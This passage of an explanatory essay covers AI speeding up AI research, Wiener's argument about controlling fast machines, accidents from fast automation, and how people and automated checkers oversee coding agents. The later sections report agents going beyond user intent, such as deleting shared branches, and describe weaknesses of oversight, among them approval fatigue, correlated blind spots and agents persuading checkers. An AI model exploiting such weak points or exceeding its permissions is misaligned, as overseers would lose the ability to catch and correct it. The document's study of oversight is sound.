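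In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public document understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

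On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is broadly compatible with METR's estimate. METR's factor of two covers all causes, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR's error range is so wide that nobody could say in which month the true figure passed two.

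### Choosing the next experiment

If experiments must happen in order, the best way to save time may be to run fewer of them. Researchers often call the ability to choose the right ones "taste", and many have expected people to stay better at this than machines. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to take, where success is vague or slow to appear.

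TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures part of this ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model taking the test designs the experiments and draws the conclusions. The same coding agent carries out the work for everyone, so programming skill makes little difference. The score reflects how much computing power it takes to reach a given result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task. Overall, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

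They found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best model at the start of the period would have needed roughly four times as much computing power as the best expert attempt. A laboratory that can choose experiments this well can finish a long series sooner by running fewer of them, for example five instead of twenty, even if each experiment takes as long as before. But eight tasks are a small sample, and someone else had already decided that those problems were worth solving.

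Epoch AI got less favorable results in November, when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the output by hand, and no model met the standard they expect of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that has to judge its own research.

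Both results can be right. A model may be excellent at choosing experiments for a given problem and still be poor at noticing which problems or results are important. People in a laboratory would then spend less time planning experiments and more time choosing goals and judging results. Naam adds that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied.

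The researcher Ege Erdil expects the remaining work to take a long time to automate. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that AI progress needs more computing power for experiments as well as more researchers, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

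METR's findings count somewhat against that argument, since progress sped up while training compute grew no faster than before. But compute was still growing, so the findings don't show how quickly Anthropic would advance on a fixed supply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi extrapolates in the other direction and suggests that AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. One doubling is too little evidence for a date that early, but it also makes Erdil's median of 2040 look rather late. A 20% chance before 2029 is in any case large for an event of this size.

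### What a laboratory can do without asking

The argument that deployment takes time is weakest inside an AI company. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and unreleased models produced much of the speed-up that METR measured. The company was using them before any customer could buy or refuse them. Axios reported in November that many employees doubt Anthropic can safely release its strongest models at all, but those models can help with research even if the company never releases them.

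Researchers at Anthropic still set the goals in that process, judge the results and decide when to start an expensive training run, and their managers could tell them to slow down. But these people work for one employer and can settle a question in an afternoon. They also know a rival may be using its own models to catch up, so they have a strong reason to hand over any decision a model can make nearly as well.

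Outsiders have more control over the laboratory's supplies. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and needs chips, electricity and usually a town's permission. If Trammell or Erdil is right, a shortage of chips could therefore force AI research to wait for outsiders' slow decisions again. METR's tentative finding suggests this is unlikely to happen at Anthropic within a year.

Some uses of a better model are delayed far longer than others. The model can find a fault in a program or prove a theorem on its first day. It can also propose a better drug than rentosertib that day, but patients would still wait years for the trials. If Anthropic merely keeps up its present pace, its models will make six to eight years of progress at the old rate in the three or four years from the first dose to the end of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial and review.

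## Can people control machines that act faster than they can react?

People who start a machine may not be able to stop it in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 he argued that people could lose control of a machine simply because they are slow, even if it was no cleverer than they were.

### Wiener's argument

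Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always correct a machine because they built it. He accepted that they might sooner or later understand any machine they could make. But a fast machine may finish its task before they understand it, so they may work out what went wrong too late to correct it.

Wiener thought an off switch was not enough. People control things by feedback. They act, see the result and adjust. Wiener compared an operator who lacks timely information to a patient with ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The patient's muscles may be healthy, but he can't stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not know, until too late, that it is time to use it.

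A person who can see a problem may still need time to find the solution. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. His master returns just in time. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It may bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

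This example is less reassuring than the chair workshop, where a faster saw made no difference to output. The bottle factory's bottleneck is demand, which limits sales as the theory predicts, but the machine keeps using up glass, fuel and wages. A slow step limits how much good a fast machine can do, but not how much it can waste or damage.

Toyota's cards would have saved the owner, because they halt a station soon after the next one stops taking its parts. The information goes straight to the machine without waiting for a manager to notice, so the owner's slowness matters less. This works well for unsold bottles because they are easy to count, but many kinds of harm are hard to count.

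### Samuel's reply

Wiener's evidence included a program at IBM that learned to play checkers (draughts). After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have fully effective control over them. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September.

"A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Arthur L. Samuel wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and, except for occasional malfunctions, produces only what people have put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

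This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will develop wills of their own, though it fits less well with present AI models, which learn much of their behaviour from examples that nobody has fully read. But it doesn't answer the point about speed. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, and ruins him because he learns too late that the instruction was wrong. Wiener agreed that people supply the purpose, and concluded that if they cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

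Samuel's exception for occasional malfunctions is also less safe than it sounds. A machine that malfunctions once in a million actions and takes 1,000 actions a second malfunctions about every 17 minutes.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described computers as a million times as fast as the brain, yet still thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had a point about blame, and in 1981 he could say that the disasters had mostly not happened. But people still need time to correct their mistakes, and they have very little when a machine acts a million times faster than they do.

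### How much harm comes before the correction

The amount a machine does before somebody stops it depends on its speed and on three human delays. If it takes *r* actions a second, and people need *n* seconds to notice a problem, *d* to decide what to do and *a* to act, the number of actions before the correction is

*N* = *r* × (*n* + *d* + *a*)

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a second, and its operator needs 20 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 8 to decide and 2 to stop it. By the time it stops, the system has taken 30,000 actions. The table shows how that total changes when one part of the example changes.

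| Change | Actions before the system stops |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| The operator decides twice as fast | 26,000 |
| The machine runs ten times as fast | 300,000 |
| The owner limits the machine to 10 actions a second | 300 |
| Software detects the fault and stops the machine within a tenth of a second | 100 |

Training the operator helps a little, but even someone who responded to every fault within a quarter of a second would let 250 actions through. Slowing the machine or stopping it automatically would reduce that number much more.

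The formula also shows why slow machines can be dangerous. A factory that makes only one bottle a second will make about 16 million bottles before it stops if its owner takes six months to notice a problem.

The calculation assumes that every action does the same amount of harm, that the machine keeps a steady speed and that the first attempt to stop it works. Official investigations of three accidents show how wrong those assumptions can be.

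### The stock market on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index closed 348 points down.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took nearly five months to reconstruct the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their report is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary. The crash began in the E-Mini, a contract that lets traders buy or sell exposure to 500 large companies at once.

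| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The contract loses about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It loses another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
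| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares change hands for a penny, and others for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |

The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few people wanted to keep the contracts.

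Traders could see prices falling but didn't know why. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, as designed, to give staff time to assess the situation. The staff then had to work out whether the price data were correct and whether the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

Trading firms could withdraw from the market, and a significant number did. Each withdrawal made sense for the firm, but when many left at once, sellers of some shares found no real buyers. Their orders were filled at a penny because market makers, firms that agree to always quote a price, had met that duty with absurdly low bids while not really trading. Some firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

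The firms' own pauses worsened the crisis in individual shares, while the exchange's five-second halt seems to have helped the E-Mini. Nobody could have investigated anything in five seconds, so the halt probably worked by stopping every seller at once and giving buy orders time to build up. People helped over the next quarter of an hour, once they had checked their data and started buying again.

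A poorly designed selling program started the crash. The same fund company had run a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number sold in 20 minutes. A program that sold more slowly when prices fell would have done less damage, even at the same computing speed. But the last and steepest part of the fall took 15 seconds, too little time for any trader to understand it.

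The market crashed in minutes, but regulators needed more than six years to establish part of the cause, which is almost exactly the late criticism Wiener described. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao, a trader in Britain, admitted adding to the imbalance between buyers and sellers that day. For more than four hours, he ran a program that placed very large sell orders he meant to cancel. When he withdrew them at 2:40 pm, they made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on the books.

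### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight computers.

The computers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. The eighth computer still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. The new software used the same on-off setting that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven computers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending out orders because it could not detect when a customer's order had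 been filled.

Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A clerk repeating the same mistake by hand every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in that time.

Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 am, one of the firm's systems sent 97 automatic emails that named the old code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as warnings and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large, unexplained holding build up in one account. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the holding came from.

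Knight's staff could have disconnected the system from the market, but the company had no procedure for deciding when to do so. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In the process, they removed the new software from the seven computers that were working properly, which reactivated the old code there as well and increased the harm.

Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. At the average rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. If software had stopped it there, and losses had been in the same proportion to the trades, Knight would have lost around $140,000.

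The SEC blamed the missing controls and noted that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also found that without such controls, speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme one. Both findings seem right, since poor design caused the error and speed turned it into a disaster within 45 minutes. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million.

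### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Their system sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

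The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several problems that made it harder for the Patriot crew to identify the aircraft. The Tornado's equipment for answering identification queries had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The unit's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a narrower definition based on what Iraq possessed would have been safer.

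If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real missile might have killed them.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Its author is an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. On 2 April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the units below him were in automatic mode, so any launcher that was ready would fire without a further order. An interceptor launched and, with no ballistic missile to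 hit, struck a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame them either.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, described a missile-defence system that was largely automatic because its designers expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so one fatal mistake in every 20,000 flights was enough to destroy two aircraft. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among only 11 engagements. The system also engaged all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or loss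 of life.

Time was short in both shootings, but that was not the main fault. Working identification equipment, loaded codes or a better radio link would probably have saved the Tornado even in the same minute. In the second shooting, commanders had deliberately added a delay, but it failed because one command both ended the delay and fired the missile. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootings as evidence that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

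More time helps only if people can use it. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In 1992 he had warned the U.S. Army about relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. The Army has since changed the system's hardware, software and procedures, and now trains crews to question what the system reports. But according to Hawley, similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

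### Harm that people can undo

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 pm levels. The officials were thousands of times slower than the computers, but that didn't matter because an exchange can reverse a trade hours later. Slow supervision is enough only when the harm can be reversed, and nobody could reverse the missile launches.

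Speed alone is a poor guide to danger. When Sumner's agents began to undo one another's work on Bun, he lost only a few minutes of machine time, because nobody was using the code yet. A machine that acted once a day would need closer supervision than those agents if its daily action was to release a drug.

Harm can often be undone only for a limited time, so a supervisor has to act before that time runs out. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, someone who checks once a week can restore whatever an AI agent deleted by mistake. A daily check is usually too late, however, when a bank can recall a payment only within an hour. Keeping deleted files longer or delaying payments improves control without requiring anyone to react faster.

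Undoing actions also takes work, and more actions take more work to undo. Suppose the system that took 30,000 actions in half a minute was changing customer records, and a person needs two minutes to correct each one. The repair would take that person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Each change is easy to reverse, but customers may have relied on the wrong records before they are corrected.

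Somebody must also be willing to reverse the damage. Under the exchanges' rule in 2010, an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back. Knight's loss was partly a transfer, since some traders on the other side got better prices than they would otherwise have had. Knight lost its independence the following year, when its parent company merged with a rival.

Sometimes acting and waiting can both do permanent harm. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

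People who cannot intervene in time have to make their decisions beforehand, in the rules they give the machine. They normally improve rules by trying them and correcting mistakes, which is hard when one mistake may be final. Wiener gave nuclear war as the extreme case. Nobody could train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, because the human race would probably be dead by then. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and if a game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might learn a strategy that won on points but led to the country's destruction.

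## Would people keep checking once checking is the slow step?

A fast machine is less dangerous if its work has to wait until somebody has checked it. But a firm slowed down by checking can speed up at once by skipping it, because an unchecked contract looks just like a checked one and a client can sign it the same day. The chair workshop can't skip assembly, because nobody will buy a heap of cut parts, so a faster saw can't raise output when assembly is the slow step. The arithmetic of bottlenecks therefore doesn't support the assumption, in the argument about deployment, that work will wait for checking because people won't hand their decisions over to machines.

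### The cost of doing the work and the cost of checking it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the choice of whether to keep checking. Each task in their model has a cost for a machine to do it and a cost for a person to check the result.

Imagine all the tasks in an economy lined up from the easiest to automate to the hardest, each with a number *i* between 0 and 1. In the simplified version of the model, the cost of automating a task is

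*i* / *K*

where *K* stands for the computing power and knowledge that machines can draw on. A firm automates the task when this cost falls below a person's wage, *w*. If the wage is 1 and *K* is 0.4, machines are cheaper at the easiest 40% of tasks. If *K* doubles, they are cheaper at 80%.

The cost of checking a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*

where *t* is the time it takes for a mistake to show and *S* is the checker's experience. Some mistakes in a program show within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the decision was sound. Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has an *S* of 2. Checking costs $50 if mistakes show within an hour, and $100,000 if they take a working year of 2,000 hours. A firm that will spend up to $1,000 on checking pays for the first check but not the second.

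Catalini and colleagues count that whole year as time spent checking, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. This probably overstates the time checking takes, since being responsible for something rarely takes up all of a person's time. But slow feedback still makes checking harder, and more computing power does little to speed up the feedback.

The two costs divide work into four zones.

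| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: translating a program that already has thorough tests | Runaway risk zone: writing a huge program whose flaws may stay hidden for years |
| **A person is cheaper** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: choosing which unproven company to fund |

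Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen because computing capacity (*K*) grows with every new data centre, while checkers gain experience slowly.

Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard. When *K* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the safe industrial zone grows from 20% of tasks to 40%, and so does the runaway risk zone. Better machines therefore increase both well-checked and unchecked work. The gap goes from minus 10 points to plus 30, but it is a poor warning sign because it is negative at the start, when a fifth of all tasks are already in the risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the risk zone is what matters, but in their equations machines drift away from what people intended only when the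 gap is positive.

### Why it can pay to skip the check

The runaway risk zone does harm only if firms use machines in it, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that many will. In their model, the limit on checking caps how much machine work is reliably useful, but it doesn't necessarily stop firms from using machines beyond that point.

A firm may skip a worthwhile check if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose each piece of its output has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $100, and a $30 check would prevent it. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would buy the check. But if customers and strangers bear nine-tenths of it, the firm's expected loss is only $10. It then saves an average of $20 per piece by not checking, while other people lose an average of $90. The firm has a financial reason to check only if it bears more than 30% of the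 damage.

Economists call a harm to outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this externality a "Trojan Horse" because the output looks sound when it arrives. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps pupils satisfied by giving them the answers. Its scores look excellent, and the school may not find out for years how little the pupils learned.

Competition makes skipping checks more tempting. If one firm checks its work and its rival does not, the rival delivers sooner and charges less, and customers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will choose the rival.

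These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, which nobody has tested as a whole. The model takes wages, firms' checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that unchecked machine work adds nothing to useful output, even when the work is correct. This undervalues unchecked work, since an accurate translation is useful whether or not anyone reviewed it. The claim that checking caps the value of AI depends on this assumption, but the argument that firms may gain by skipping checks doesn't.

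The cost of checking is also less rigid than summaries suggest. In the model, better monitoring tools lower it by shortening *t*, and training lowers it by raising *S*. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), however, describes the time a person needs for checking as fixed by biology.

### What happens to the checked share when output grows

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simpler formula for how much work people can check. Let *G* be the number of pieces of work, *V* the human capacity for checking, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) the capacity that each piece uses up. Machines can do a share *m* of the checking mechanically, at any volume. The share of work that gets checked is

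*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (κ*G*)

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have half the capacity they would need for the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, people have only a quarter of the capacity they need, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

As the number of pieces doubles from 100 to 200 and the share checked falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the number left unchecked triples from 40 to 120. If machines could do all the checking, so that *m* was 1, everything would still get checked.

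The formula describes only capacity, not whether the unchecked pieces wait in a queue, as they did for the overloaded reviewer, or go out anyway. It also treats human capacity as fixed, which is reasonable for a sudden jump in output but less so over several years.

Academic publishing shows that the capacity to check work can grow. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that in the same year the conference began requiring authors to review other people's papers, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. The rule didn't cover the senior academics who weigh up the reviews, and their load rose from 11.6 to 14.1 papers each. Gan found that papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, but that since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers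 less confident. The conference kept checking papers, though each check may now be less thorough.

### Approving without reading

A person assigned to check a machine's work can also stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong, and to miss problems it doesn't flag. Gan and Gan cite a research review that found this bias in experts too, and found that training and instructions had not prevented it.

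Approval fatigue is a related problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop looking closely at them. It also notes that developers use shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because each one is usually safe.

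Coding agents ask for approval before taking actions that could cause damage, such as deleting files. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of permission decisions, points out that the user has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the task. Reviewing the finished code is no substitute because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, an agent may have read a password or run a command that left no trace in the code. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking to do, quickly grew annoyed, and began giving it blanket permission for common commands.

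That experience seems to be common. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of such requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. But 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about commands. When Claude asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. People may examine a machine's work more carefully when they have one substantial decision to make instead of many small ones.

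More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

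The testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer without stopping. But even if people doing real work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

### How experienced users supervise

Earlier measurements are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's use of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work between a user's request and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

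Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step in advance and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is sensible if they can undo the damage, but stepping in comes too late for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimated were only 0.8% of those it sampled from its business customers' agents.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of vigilance, because people sometimes interrupt an agent to speed it up. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

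People also supervised hard tasks less than easy ones. Among business customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which would fit with people dropping checks that slow them down. The gap may also arise because complex tasks come from more experienced users. The measurements cover one company's products, Claude did the classifying, and customers may run further checks that Anthropic cannot see.

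### Handing the check to a machine

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding tool on most individual and team plans, so a second AI program now checks each risky action in place of the user. If it blocks an action as dangerous, the coding tool tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving risky actions. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

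Anthropic's auto mode replaced a human check with an automatic one, and removing this slow step appears to have raised output. Among business teams that adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests, although keener users may also have been the first to switch. This counts against the premise that people will keep making the decisions themselves. It doesn't show that firms will give up checking altogether, because auto mode still includes an automatic check.

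The automatic check did far better than the testers on the experiment's dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to 943. Auto mode sessions in ordinary use were also less likely to contain serious harm that the user had not asked for. That comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded them.

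The automatic check does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the project's code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review where mistakes would be serious.

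An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose each checker misses one error in ten. If three checkers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will still miss about one in twenty, and adding a hundred more copies won't help. Trammell raised the same concern about research teams made up of identical copies. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work to better human work, which suggests another way an AI checker could go wrong.

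Catalini and colleagues warn that this shortcut creates false confidence, because more checking is recorded while actual protection may fall. In their model, machines drift from people's intentions much faster when AI does the checking than when people do. But they assume the size of this difference rather than measuring it. They also compare AI checkers with people who check properly, and the experiment suggests that people often fail to do so when they face a long series of requests.

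People's mistakes also aren't always independent of the machine's. Testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that Anthropic's program failed to block, compared with about 15% of those it did block. Six cases are too few to say much, but the commands the program missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

Developers can make a checker more independent by limiting what it sees. Anthropic's checking program gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. In tests, this worked better than showing it everything. It does not protect against a blind spot that both models picked up in training, and at launch the checker and the agent both ran on Claude models.

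### Losing the skill to check

A good automatic checker can erode the skills of the people who are supposed to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work that kept its operators in practice and leaves them the rare emergencies that need the most skill.

Gan and Gan model an organisation deciding how much practice to give its human checkers. Practice costs money because people work more slowly than machines. Human skill and the automatic checker both help to find errors, so as the checker improves, each extra hour of practice prevents fewer errors. The organisation therefore pays for less practice. In a numerical illustration, this creates a trade-off between improving the automatic checker and keeping people in practice.

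| Automatic checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In this model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker reduces its total costs. On these figures, the better checker finds more errors overall unless it is out of action nearly a fifth of the time. But finding more errors may not mean less harm if errors are most harmful during a breakdown, or if someone who wants to cause harm waits for one.

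Retraining people after the failure comes too late to catch the first errors. If training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs. It can also tell its checkers to be more suspicious. If they raise their false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the moment of failure instead of 21.5%, but they also reject much more good work. With the best checker, keeping people skilled enough to find at least half of the errors during any breakdown adds about 15% to the organisation's costs. That seems a reasonable expense for a hospital, but a struggling company could easily cut it.

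The numbers are illustrative, but doctors may already be losing skill in this way. In a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort may also have contributed to the drop. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of manual landing skill than total flying experience. Some regulators already require recent practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every three months.

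Automation could also reduce the number of people who ever acquire the skill. Junior staff learn to recognise bad work partly by doing the work themselves, and firms are giving more of that work to machines. In the simplified model of Catalini and colleagues, experience eventually settles at

*S* = (work + practice) / *d*

where *d* is the share of experience that people lose each year. If work is 0.5, deliberate practice is zero and *d* is 0.1, experience settles at 5. If machines take over four-fifths of the work, it falls towards 1, and checking becomes five times as expensive. Simulated cases could make up the difference, but somebody would have to pay for practice that used to come free with the job. Checkers may also help to replace themselves, since their corrections become training data for the next model.

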